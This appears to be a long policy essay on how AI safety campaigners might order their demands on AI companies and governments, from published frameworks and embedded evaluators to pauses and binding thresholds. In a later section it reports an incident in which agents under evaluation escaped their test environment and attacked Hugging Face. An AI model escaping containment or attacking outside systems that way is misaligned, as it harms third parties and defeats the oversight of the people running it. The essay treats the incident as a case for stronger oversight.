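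Precise wording makes a demand harder to win, can go out of date within months, and encourages companies to do only what the text requires. Tech Policy Press warned that the 2023 commitments could shrink into "a narrow compliance exercise" even though they were loosely worded. Campaigners can reduce these problems by leaving technical details to a named outside body, as animal advocates did with chicken breeds. If a company will accept only some of the terms, the publication terms are usually the ones to keep, because they let outsiders discover what is wrong with the rest.

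The dates, numbers and named bodies in this table are illustrations:

| Demand | Weak version a company could offer | Wording that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | A document that lists risks and promises "appropriate measures" | "By 1 March we will publish, for each risk, the test result that triggers action, what we will then do and who decides. We will publish the results within 30 days of every release." |
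| Outside testing | A contractor tries the finished model for a few days, and the company summarizes the findings | "Before we release a model or use it widely ourselves, a tester chosen by CAISI will have four weeks with it, including a version without safeguards, and will publish the findings." |
| Embedded evaluators | A consultant with a desk, other contracts with the company and no access to training records | "For two years, at least four evaluators who do no other business with us will have the same access as our own risk staff. We may redact only security, privacy and trade secrets, and they may say whether their conclusions depend on what we removed." |
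| Safety spending | Existing product work under a new heading | "We will use 5% of our computing power for safety research that we were not already doing in 2026. We will publish the research, and an outside auditor will confirm the share." |
| A pause | A gap between training runs, or a halt to releases while internal training continues | "From 1 June until a named regulator confirms that the agreed safeguards work, we will do nothing to make our frontier models more capable, including those we use only internally. Auditors may inspect every computer we own or rent." |
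| A threshold | A level far above current models, on a test the company runs and can replace | "If a model scores above the agreed level on a test run by a named regulator, we will not use or release it until the regulator approves our safeguards. Only the regulator can change the test or raise the level." |

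## Why do advocates disagree about the order?

In 2024 Johnston asked Cognition only for an industry-standard safety policy. According to The Midas Project's launch announcement, Johnston was at the time also a volunteer and board member at PauseAI, which wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI. So people can share an ultimate aim and still choose different first demands. They mostly disagree about how companies, voters and governments will react, and some of their predictions can now be checked.

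### Start with the laggards

The Midas Project describes AI risk as partly a market failure. Most consumers think the industry should slow down but have no obvious way to show it through what they buy, so companies race. Johnston considered regulation the most promising remedy, but it was coming too slowly, and nobody yet knew which safeguards would work best. In the meantime, campaigners could expose the least responsible companies and press them to catch up with the rest.

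Johnston contrasted this with activists who dismissed voluntary policies as "safety washing" or demanded nothing less than a global moratorium. Johnston thought much of their work was valuable but saw room for smaller, targeted demands too.

The weakness of starting with laggards is that it only asks them to match the leading companies. Even if they all catch up, the industry will be only as safe as its leaders, and advocates will need another way to get the leaders to improve.

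### One demand that everyone can understand

In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) proposes copying the movement against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. In 1980 the defense analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the US and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg argued that a simple freeze on both sides would be far more popular than campaigns against single weapons, which most of the public avoided because they involved technical arguments and asked only one side to act.

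Forsberg was right about that. The same year, 59% of voters in western Massachusetts districts that Ronald Reagan carried backed a nuclear freeze in a local ballot. Later freeze measures went before about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. In June 1982, about a million people rallied in New York.

The effect on policy is harder to judge. Neither government adopted the freeze, and their first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles came in 1987, seven years after Forsberg's proposal.

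A simple demand also lets people with different worries march together. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the climate movement's many tactics work because its groups agree on one overall goal. But an AI freeze would have to end at some point, and a simple demand postpones the argument about the conditions for ending it. People who fear for their jobs would probably want different conditions from people who fear extinction.

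### A halt from the start

PauseAI wants to stop frontier development everywhere until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Its *Theory of Change* argues that one country is unlikely to pause alone, because companies and governments gain so much from having the most powerful AI.

PauseAI sees two ways to get an international pause. A small group of countries could start a treaty that others join, or campaigners could target the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and ASML supplies the machines. PauseAI argues that if any of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to stop.

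The steps in this strategy are recruiting, protesting, lobbying and informing the public. It includes no intermediate demands on AI developers. In practice, PauseAI does make smaller demands. For example, it pressed Google over the late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that people could control, so a careful developer would end in the same disaster as a careless one. In November 2025 its governance researchers published a draft treaty, to be led by the US and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's heaviest duties begin. MIRI also has an intermediate demand that no company has to agree to. It wants governments to build the legal and technical means to halt AI development before deciding to use them.

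The "Freeze AI Now" walkout of 20 October 2026 had broader support. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and labor unions launched its organizer, the nonprofit Irreplaceable, in August. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen and Stop The AI Race. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses, though only about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's office.

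The protesters wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set rules. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described the demand as a national freeze. A national freeze is simpler than Forsberg's proposal, but it lacks the promise that the other side will stop too, which Forsberg considered part of the appeal.

Irreplaceable's intermediate demands are for politicians. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* has a goal for each year:

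- 2026: recruit people who are already angry about data centers, layoffs and what AI is doing to children.
- 2027: agree on a federal agenda with labor, consumer, child safety and climate groups.
- 2028: press every candidate to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown".
- 2029: push a new president and Congress to act within their first hundred days.
- 1 January 2030: have binding rules in force.

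This is an escalation ladder too, although it requires nothing of AI companies until the law binds them. It is also somewhat at odds with a demand to freeze AI now.

The AI Futures Project has moved close to this group's position. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the US should pause AI R&D as soon as possible to buy time and show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

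| Advocate | First demand | Demands in between | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | A safety policy that meets the industry standard | Better practices, starting with the companies furthest behind | Companies |
| Stop The AI Race | A conditional promise to pause | None from the companies | Chief executives, and lately a city government |
| PauseAI | A worldwide halt | None in its strategy, but some in its campaigns | Governments and chip suppliers |
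| MIRI | An international halt | The means to carry one out | Governments |
| Irreplaceable | A national freeze | Support from candidates | Politicians |
| AI Futures Project | A US pause on AI R&D | Talks with China during the pause | The US government |

### The 2023 dispute over scaling policies

Advocates had a version of this argument in autumn 2023, after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argued that widespread, high-quality policies of this kind would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and called the policies a first step.

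*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* also argued that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. But it said that even early policies made protective measures more urgent, and made a pause more likely if a company couldn't put those measures in place quickly. Some defenders thought a good policy was the best available way to get a pause, because it specified exactly when a developer had to stop.

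Critics thought the policies could do harm. Simeon Campos, posting as simeon_c, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that they lacked basic parts of risk management, understated the danger and let companies promise a lot while delivering little. Campos wrote that "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name if a developer couldn't rule out a 1% risk of extinction. He proposed calling the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and beginning each one by explaining what it was not. Other critics feared that the policies would lead legislators to think the problem was under control.

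The campaign group ControlAI attacked the policies with advertisements that quoted AI leaders on existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Johnston objected. Johnston was glad that leaders spoke openly about the danger and that companies published policies, even inadequate ones, but argued that using these statements and policies against companies might teach them to say and publish less. It would also direct the public's anger at the most candid companies.

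An example with invented numbers shows when this would happen. Suppose a company loses 2 units by writing a policy, and 5 units from criticism if it has none. If publishing gives critics material that raises the loss from criticism to 6, the company loses 8 units by publishing and 5 by staying silent, so it stays silent. If critics ease off to 2 units once it publishes, it loses only 4 and publishes. Campaigners can therefore keep criticizing weak policies without discouraging publication, as long as the criticism of companies with no policy is harsher by more than the loss from writing one.

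One commenter defended the advertisements, arguing that if leaders privately thought AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within a decade or two, the public had a right to know and to ask why they were building it. Johnston replied that campaigners were in a repeated game with the companies, in which they should cooperate when a company behaves well and retaliate only when it doesn't. The commenter then said that ControlAI probably saw the companies as "already defecting" by building systems they knew might kill everyone, though the commenter didn't share that view.

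The two sides were using different baselines. A developer with a scaling policy is cooperating compared with a rival that publishes nothing, which is Johnston's baseline, but not compared with a company that declines to build dangerous AI at all. Johnston's baseline is more useful for deciding whom to praise if a company will keep building regardless of what campaigners do. But if campaigners might get it to stop, praising its policy could weaken the case for stopping.

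Johnston's fear that companies would go quiet has not come true so far. At Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Irreplaceable's walkout page used ControlAI's method again, quoting Amodei, Altman and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Six weeks after the walkout, Anthropic and OpenAI published new proposals for limits. But nobody can count the warnings executives decided not to give, and both companies had their own reasons to ask for regulation.

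Campos's fear of overpromising has held up better, since Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026.

### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Another commenter told Johnston that belligerent activism makes moderate demands look more reasonable. Social scientists call this a radical flank effect. For example, one organization could attack AI leaders for hypocrisy while another praised them for speaking out.

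Johnston accepted that extreme action on an issue in general might help moderates, but saw no evidence that attacking a particular reform makes that reform more likely. In Johnston's experience, animal activists who called cage-free eggs a scam only strengthened the myth that the reform was meaningless, although evidence showed that it nearly halved the hours hens spent suffering. The commenter retracted the objection and agreed that it was better to praise a small improvement, or say nothing, and then push harder.

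Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found support for the general effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked less extreme by comparison. A group with a radical agenda but ordinary tactics had no such effect.

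Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the British public before and after Just Stop Oil's protests on a London motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

Rogers gave Transformer a similar example. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was unpopular, but Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a much more prominent issue. Insulate Britain said its direct action had failed, while more moderate groups gained traction and won policy changes.

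None of this research tested Johnston's point, which was about radicals attacking the moderates' own reform. The experiments also suggest that PauseAI's larger demands alone won't make The Midas Project look more reasonable, because PauseAI uses ordinary tactics and forbids its members to break the law.

Confrontation also has risks. Rogers warned that violence can damage a whole movement. Transformer reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to an activist said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, but such a scare could make companies less willing to let any campaigner in.

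### How much time is left?

A ladder takes time to climb. Suppose campaigners who demand a binding limit immediately have a 10% chance of winning it each year. Others spend two years on easier steps, after which their chance rises to 30% a year. The chances of having won by the deadline are:

| Years left | Demand the limit now | Spend two years on early steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0% |
| 3 | 27% | 30% |
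| 5 | 41% | 66% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how two people who agree completely about politics could choose different orders if one expects dangerous AI in two years and the other in five.

Forecasts of that date vary widely. The historical movements that advocates cite were slow. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the campaign against the British slave trade, but it took 20 years to ban the trade and about 30 more to end slavery.

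The evidence on how long the partial measures would delay AI progress is somewhat better. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The group thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, so it considers these measures useful first steps but far from sufficient. The estimates come from its own forecasting model and are very uncertain.

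Häggström compares frontier AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei would slow development a little, while Häggström would stop it. Whether slowing down helps depends on how close development is to catastrophe, which nobody knows.

### Do early wins build a movement or drain it?

The nuclear freeze campaign suggests that early wins can build a movement, but its early wins were ballot measures, which campaigners could win only by recruiting thousands of voters. A company can grant a safety policy after a few meetings, without anyone new joining the movement.

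Experts have won several concessions from governments in that quieter way. Transformer credits insiders with President Biden's 2023 executive order, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. Trump later revoked the order, and the EU began weakening and delaying its rules. A larger movement might have defended both, although Trump could have ignored it.

The egg campaigns suggest the opposite, since new pledges stopped when advocates stopped campaigning. Neither case is a close match for AI. A reasonable guess is that an early win builds a movement if many people had to work for it and it leaves them an obvious next demand.

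Advocates also disagree about whether they want a mass movement. Leicht has argued that simplistic messages would probably take over such a movement, and that it would end up pushing unworkable proposals. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks involving the public is not very dangerous. The walkout is too recent to show who is right.

### Do partial measures make the race look acceptable?

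Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate campaigners learned not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. In this view, a respected safety policy makes a developer look like one of the good companies, so governments feel less need to stop it.

The evidence is mixed. Legislators borrowed from published frameworks to write stronger bills, so the frameworks did not end the debate. But Trump used the White House accord to argue that companies can police themselves. The difference may lie in who presents a measure as sufficient. METR described scaling policies as a first step from the beginning, while a president who opposes regulation has good reason to present an accord as the final step. Campos's proposal to require companies to state the limits of each voluntary policy would place almost no burden on them and might reduce the problem.

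### Companies or governments?

Johnston began with companies because governments were slow. PauseAI, MIRI and Irreplaceable favor targeting governments because one company can't stop a race, and other groups took the same approach in 2026. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the group Guardrails Action warned candidates to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulation.

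Governments so far look like the better target for demands that would heavily burden developers. Petitions and marches aimed at companies have won little that anyone can trace to them, while California obtained a binding agreement from OpenAI. Companies have moved faster than governments on less burdensome demands. Anthropic let in embedded evaluators within weeks of proposing them, and federal law still doesn't require them.

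The two targets are also connected, because companies influence elections. A network of political groups called Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates. Brockman, one of its backers, co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits in November 2026. Campaigners could reasonably ask him whether the money will now go to candidates who favor such limits.

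### Must checks come before limits?

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators. Lifland also supports evaluators but wouldn't wait for them before giving the government power to block models. Lifland admits that the science of risk assessment is so immature that some decisions about which models to block will inevitably be contested, but would still give the government this power because the alternative is to trust the companies. Grace adds that a badly designed rule will usually just slow AI down by accident, which matters far less than failing to stop something dangerous.

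Cruder limits, such as the AI Futures Project's pause, need less checking. An international treaty would need more checking than a domestic rule, since each country would want proof that the others had stopped. No country has yet limited the pace of AI development, so the question can't be settled from experience.

### What changed in 2026

Company leaders changed their position the most. In 2023, it was mostly outsiders who demanded slower AI development, but in September 2026 Amodei demanded it too, with general support from Altman and Hassabis.

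Faster progress and frightening incidents, the reasons Amodei gave, may have contributed more to this than the ladder's early steps did. Employees also helped raise the alarm. Four days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after working at OpenAI, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

Demands from outside have grown too. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. The bill has not become law, but it brought the demand for a halt to Congress without the lower steps coming first.

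The sharpest dispute is now over whether a careful company should stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked that idea, which he calls SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes his argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*: a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and without one, humanity's chances depend on companies that take the danger seriously being ahead. In this argument, those companies are also the most likely to heed a call to stop. Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause is unlikely but thinks that calls to stop, in moderation, improve the odds whether or not one happens.

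Alexander's point matters for any ladder because Anthropic has met more of the early demands than its rivals. If it left the race, campaigners would lose the company most likely to meet the next demand and set a precedent for the others.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the fallback plan amounts to racing because "we are the good guys", which every side in a conflict believes of itself. Alexander answered that racing was never the first choice. In a passage quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second.

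Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a compromise in which one company would stop its frontier training, move its researchers to safety and product work, and resume if nobody followed. Irving argues that this could be easier to get than a conditional promise, because a company can define its own pause around its existing teams. A conditional promise obliges it to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies rarely do. Making a conditional promise still requires less of a company than pausing, so campaigners who want a pledge and those who want an actual pause could sensibly start with different demands.

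## What would a complete ladder look like, step by step?

A campaign may win only its first demand, and the four ladders differ a good deal in what that would leave it with.

| | Frameworks first | Verification first | Conditional pause first | Binding limits first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first step | Low: a few weeks of writing | Moderate: staff time and exposure of secrets | Almost nothing until rivals agree | Very high |
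| How to check it | Read the document | Ask the evaluators what they can see and publish | Read the statement, though nobody can test it until rivals move | Look for training runs |
| Hook it leaves | Text that legislators can amend | People who can check later limits | A weaker excuse for racing | A reason for companies to accept auditors, who could let them resume training |
| Risk of relabeling | High | Moderate, or high if the company controls publication | High | Low for a pause, higher for a risk score |
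| Who must act | The company or a state legislature | The company and outside evaluators | The chief executive | A national government |
| If the ladder stalls there | The public gets some information, and companies still write their own rules | Evaluators find problems and can't make anyone fix them | Nothing changes | The pause ends in a sudden restart or lasts longer than anyone planned |

Most campaigns will stall somewhere, so the last row matters at least as much as the first. A limit is the only opening step that slows AI down by itself, but it is also the only one that could easily leave things worse than before, if it ended in a sudden restart. A promise to pause would leave almost nothing lasting if the campaign stalled there, but a campaign loses little by asking for it.

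### One combined ladder

Nobody has proposed the following ladder as a whole. It is a construction from the proposals discussed so far, and its dates and numbers are illustrations. The campaign starts in January 2027 and asks a company to sign five sentences:

1. Publication: "By 31 March 2027 we will publish, for each major risk, the test result that triggers action and what we will then do. We will give six months' notice before weakening either."
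2. Evaluators: "By 30 April 2027 two outside organizations that do no other business with us will have the same access as our own risk staff. They will publish their findings, and we may redact only security, privacy and trade secrets."
3. A wait: "From 1 May 2027 we will not use a more capable new model to develop its successors until 28 days after its training ends. The wait will be 60 days once the developers on the attached list adopt the same rule."
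4. A promise to pause: "Once every developer on the attached list has signed this promise and admitted evaluators, we will stop making our frontier models more capable for 90 days, starting on a date that CAISI chooses."
5. A threshold: "From 1 January 2028 we will not use or release a model above the agreed capability level until the regulator approves our safeguards."

| Step | Proof of completion | Deadline | Hook for the next step | If the company refuses |
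|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | An outside reader can find the trigger for every risk | 31 March 2027 | Written thresholds that evaluators can check | Publish a comparison with rivals' frameworks, and ask state attorneys general whether the current one meets the law |
| Evaluators | Both organizations state publicly what they can see and what the company can redact | 30 April 2027 | People who can confirm that a company is keeping to a limit | Ask large customers and insurers to require an evaluator's report |
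| A wait | Evaluators confirm from usage records that nobody used the new model early | 1 May 2027, with a report after the first new model | A working rule with a known cost, which rivals and legislators can copy | Offer a shorter wait that lengthens as rivals join, and ask employees to press for it |
| A promise to pause | Every developer on the list has signed | 30 September 2027 | A list of participants, a starting signal and a judge | Shorten the list, or go straight to the threshold |
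| A threshold | A law is in force, or the company has signed an agreement that a state attorney general can enforce | 1 January 2028 | A regulator that can adjust the level, and a rule to offer in international talks | Take the demand to legislators, and raise it whenever the company needs official permission |

The promise to pause specifies who would pause, what would trigger it and how long it would last, which the marchers' version leaves open. This precision increases the antitrust risk Felstead describes, because a text signed by competitors looks much more like a pact than one chief executive's remark does. Campaigners would need guidance or a waiver before asking anyone to sign.

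Even without Congress, a company could sign a binding agreement with a state on a capability threshold, much as OpenAI did with California on security in 2025. A company would probably refuse to be the only one to sign, so this step may need several companies or several states at once.

Companies can't sign international agreements, but governments could follow a separate ladder of them. ABC News reported that Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. A deal to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

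### Which steps can run in parallel?

Publication, evaluation and the waiting period can all start in the same month. Evaluators can learn how a company operates while the company writes its thresholds, and Anthropic has already adopted a short waiting period on its own.

The promise to pause can't take effect until each company has evaluators. The threshold requires a regulator and an agreed test but not the promise, so campaigners can pursue both in a second round. The five steps then take only as long as two done one after another. Drafting and lobbying for a law should start on the first day because that work takes longest.

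Companies and the government can also prepare before any agreement is reached. The AI Futures Project suggests that they choose auditors now and settle what access the auditors will have, before there is any rule to enforce. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that by mid-September the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks. The signatories of the White House accord also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to Mascellino.

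The drawback of parallel demands is that they share the same pressure. In the running example, a campaign can put 12 units of pressure on a developer that refuses. Publication is a burden of 2 units and evaluators are a burden of 10, so the developer would barely accept both together. Adding a 28-day wait, at 3 units a week, would raise the total to 24, and the developer would reject all three. Parallel steps therefore work best when different people press for them. Employees might ask for the wait while state officials enforce publication.

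### Which demand should each company hear first?

Anthropic and OpenAI already ask for rules, so another framework from them would add little. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C in July, and found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. Campaigners could ask Anthropic and OpenAI to start doing, on a smaller scale, what the two companies want governments to require of everyone. Anthropic might double its wait to 28 days, and OpenAI could give its assessors the full employee-like access that Altman called a "great idea" in September. A company that refused a small version of its own proposal would have to explain why, though it could reasonably answer that its rivals haven't done it.

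If a company tends to follow its rivals, a campaign should demand that it match a specific practice by a specific date. Meta may be such a company. It rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and it signed the September accord along with everyone else. The first demand could be that Meta give evaluators the same terms METR has at Anthropic. This approach only works after a leading company has adopted the practice, so a campaign with few resources should probably persuade one willing company to adopt it before spending anything on the followers.

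For a company that publishes little, the easiest first demand is to release information that already exists. xAI fell from fourth to seventh place in the same index and received a failing grade. But in May it had signed an agreement with CAISI for tests before release, as did Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Campaigners could ask xAI to publish a summary of each result within 30 days. The company would not have to run any new tests, though CAISI might insist on keeping some findings secret. Pressure from employees looks weaker at xAI, so customers and state officials are probably better allies. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, described SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as the one conspicuous absence from the employees' statement.

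The ladder needs a different first demand for developers that release model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't withdraw it, and users can strip out its safeguards. A promise to respond to problems after release is therefore worth much less than the same promise from OpenAI. The first commitment demanded could be: "Thirty days before we release any frontier model's weights, we will publish an outside test of the model with its safeguards removed." If the test goes badly, the company can still withhold the weights.

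This demand will meet resistance on principle as well as over cost. Willison (2026) quotes an open letter from that summer that placed open weights in a long tradition of people learning from and improving existing technology. Anthropic did not sign the letter and warned of misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks, but said it had never advocated a ban. A testing requirement falls between those positions because it would not restrict most releases.

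Leverage over these developers also varies. The French company Mistral came last in the institute's index, but it sells in Europe, where the AI Act already applies. The Chinese company DeepSeek also failed, but a Western petition is unlikely to influence it, so the better route for Chinese developers is probably the government-to-government agreement on testing that Amodei described.

### How the July incident changed the demands

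In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face over several days. OpenAI disclosed the attack around 22 July, and the demands on developers then grew quickly:

- On 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked for tools to pace automated AI R&D. ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman suggested the same day that society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities.
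- On 26 August, METR published its investigation of the attack.
- On 3 September, the state legislators behind the disclosure laws called the agents' behavior a "warning shot" and asked for a pacing framework, as Bores and colleagues wrote.
- On 12 September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and coordinated pacing.
- On 16 September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, told Senate leaders that binding government standards and mandatory independent audits were the minimum they would accept.
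- On 29 September, six companies signed the White House accord.
- On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits on capabilities.

Less than 19 weeks passed between the disclosure and the November proposals. A campaign that spent six months on each step would still have been on its first step. These demands also skipped a rung, since nobody waited for a federal disclosure law before asking for evaluators, pacing or limits.

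The incident was only one cause. The statement had over 1,100 signatures on its first day, so it had probably been in preparation before OpenAI disclosed anything, and Amodei was also responding to faster AI progress. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He now expects that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

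Actual concessions grew much more slowly than demands. By early December, the companies had granted only voluntary measures, and Congress had passed nothing.

The government's first response shows one reason for the gap. On 4 August, about two weeks after the disclosure, the White House and the main developers agreed on a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models. Officials had been working on it since June and did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). They used what they had ready, which was a private, voluntary arrangement. A campaign that wants a stronger rule after the next crisis should finish the text beforehand.

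The incident also drew attention to a previously marginal demand for independent root cause investigations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work by three people at OpenAI's premises, which was enough time to describe how the agents behaved but not to find out why. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to trace such behavior to particular parts of a model's training and judge whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. A company could agree in advance: "Within ten days of a serious incident, we will give outside investigators the access they need to find its cause."

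### Triggers for skipping steps

A trigger is an event, named beforehand, that moves a campaign straight to a later demand. Naming it early keeps advocates from arguing about their response while public attention fades. It also gives a company fair warning, so that a sudden escalation looks less like punishment for its last concession. Reasonable triggers for the combined ladder might be:

- An AI agent attacks outside computers without authorization. Campaigners demand an independent investigation and go straight to the threshold.
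- Evaluators find that AI can do most of a company's research without people. The demand for a 28-day wait becomes a demand for the nine-month age limit.
- A major developer accepts a later step. Campaigners ask its rivals to match it, whatever they have accepted so far.
- A company needs something from officials or investors. Campaigners ask for a binding agreement as a condition.
- A company withdraws an earlier promise. Campaigners stop asking it for voluntary promises and turn to legislators.

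The company shouldn't decide whether a trigger has occurred, because it would have the same reasons to say no as it does when judging whether it has crossed its own thresholds. An event at one company should also change the demands on the others. Amodei argues that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, because similar but milder incidents have occurred across the industry.

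OpenAI offers an example of the fourth trigger. Basu reported that Altman had delayed the company's stock listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". When OpenAI revives the listing, campaigners can ask what changed and who outside the company has confirmed it.

Earlier steps still help a campaign that skips ahead. Suppose an incident adds 40 units of pressure to a campaign's usual 12, and the extra pressure halves every month. In the running example, a developer needs 35 units of pressure to accept the training limit once half of its competition has accepted it, or 30 if it already has evaluators in place. Without evaluators, the developer would be willing to accept the limit for only about 24 days after the incident. With them, it would be willing for about 35 days, and the extra 11 days could matter a lot if lawyers have to agree on a text.

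### If the president wants a deal within weeks

An emergency much worse than July's could reverse the order of the ladder. Some people who work on AI security expect the decisive moment to resemble the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took about three years to negotiate and two more to enter into force. A president who suddenly feared losing control of AI would call in the heads of the companies and want an arrangement within two to four weeks.

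Developers might first sign an interim charter that keeps them from letting AI improve itself without restraint, and the US would seek a matching deal with China. Inspectors, satellites and intelligence agencies would watch the few data centers large enough for the most dangerous training runs. This would give the government perhaps three months to work on better verification and a more durable agreement. Congress and other countries would become involved later.

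This is close to a limits-first ladder, because the limit comes before the means to check it properly and detailed frameworks come last. The emergency and the interim deal together would take about four months, less than one six-month step on an ordinary ladder.

Preparing for such a crisis differs from preparing for a treaty. Elaborate verification hardware can wait, because an official in a hurry won't trust a device that nobody has used, and far more money and people would become available once the crisis began. It is more useful to have a list of the relevant data centers, an inspection procedure, auditors who have already passed security checks, and agreed terms for ending the deal. The combined ladder would supply the auditors and a draft of the charter. The AI Futures Project thinks an unprepared international pause might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a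 while.

A campaign can't count on this emergency, though. The White House faced a serious incident in July and settled for voluntary measures. An interim deal could also outlast its purpose or collapse when the fear passed, and a handful of people would have made hard-to-undo choices in a few weeks. Advocates of a crisis plan still need ordinary steps in case the crisis never comes, or comes too late for anyone to respond.

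### How many steps fit before powerful AI?

Five consecutive steps starting in January 2027 would finish in mid-2029 if each took six months, at the end of 2031 if each took 12 months, and in mid-2034 if each took 18 months.

Recent experience suggests that companies can act faster than legislation. METR's team started work at Anthropic about five weeks after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. The companies that promised frameworks at Seoul had nine months to deliver them. New York's disclosure law takes effect about a year after the governor signed it. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, and passage could take years.

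Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people across mental tasks, leave a campaign very different amounts of time. In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "minimal AGI", his term for AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can, would arrive before 2028, according to Digg. By the end of 2027, a campaign would have finished two six-month steps, one 12-month step, or no 18-month steps.

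The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 in a survey published in June. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports the survey's definition as AI that outperforms experts in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person would cost. That definition is much stricter than Legg's, which explains part of the gap. The panel also answered in April and May, before the July attack and the rapid progress of the summer.

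Recent forecasting records support planning for the shorter dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd found that events the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Applying the same ratio to Legg's 13-month horizon gives a range from the end of 2027 to early 2030. This is a rough guide, since a rule that worked for 18 months may not work for the next three years.

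The finishing date of a ladder matters less than the date when something on it first restrains a company. Frameworks and some evaluators already exist, so the four ladders have different distances left to go:

| Ladder | What remains before it restrains anyone | 6-month steps | 12-month steps | 18-month steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks first | Outside checks, then a binding threshold | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
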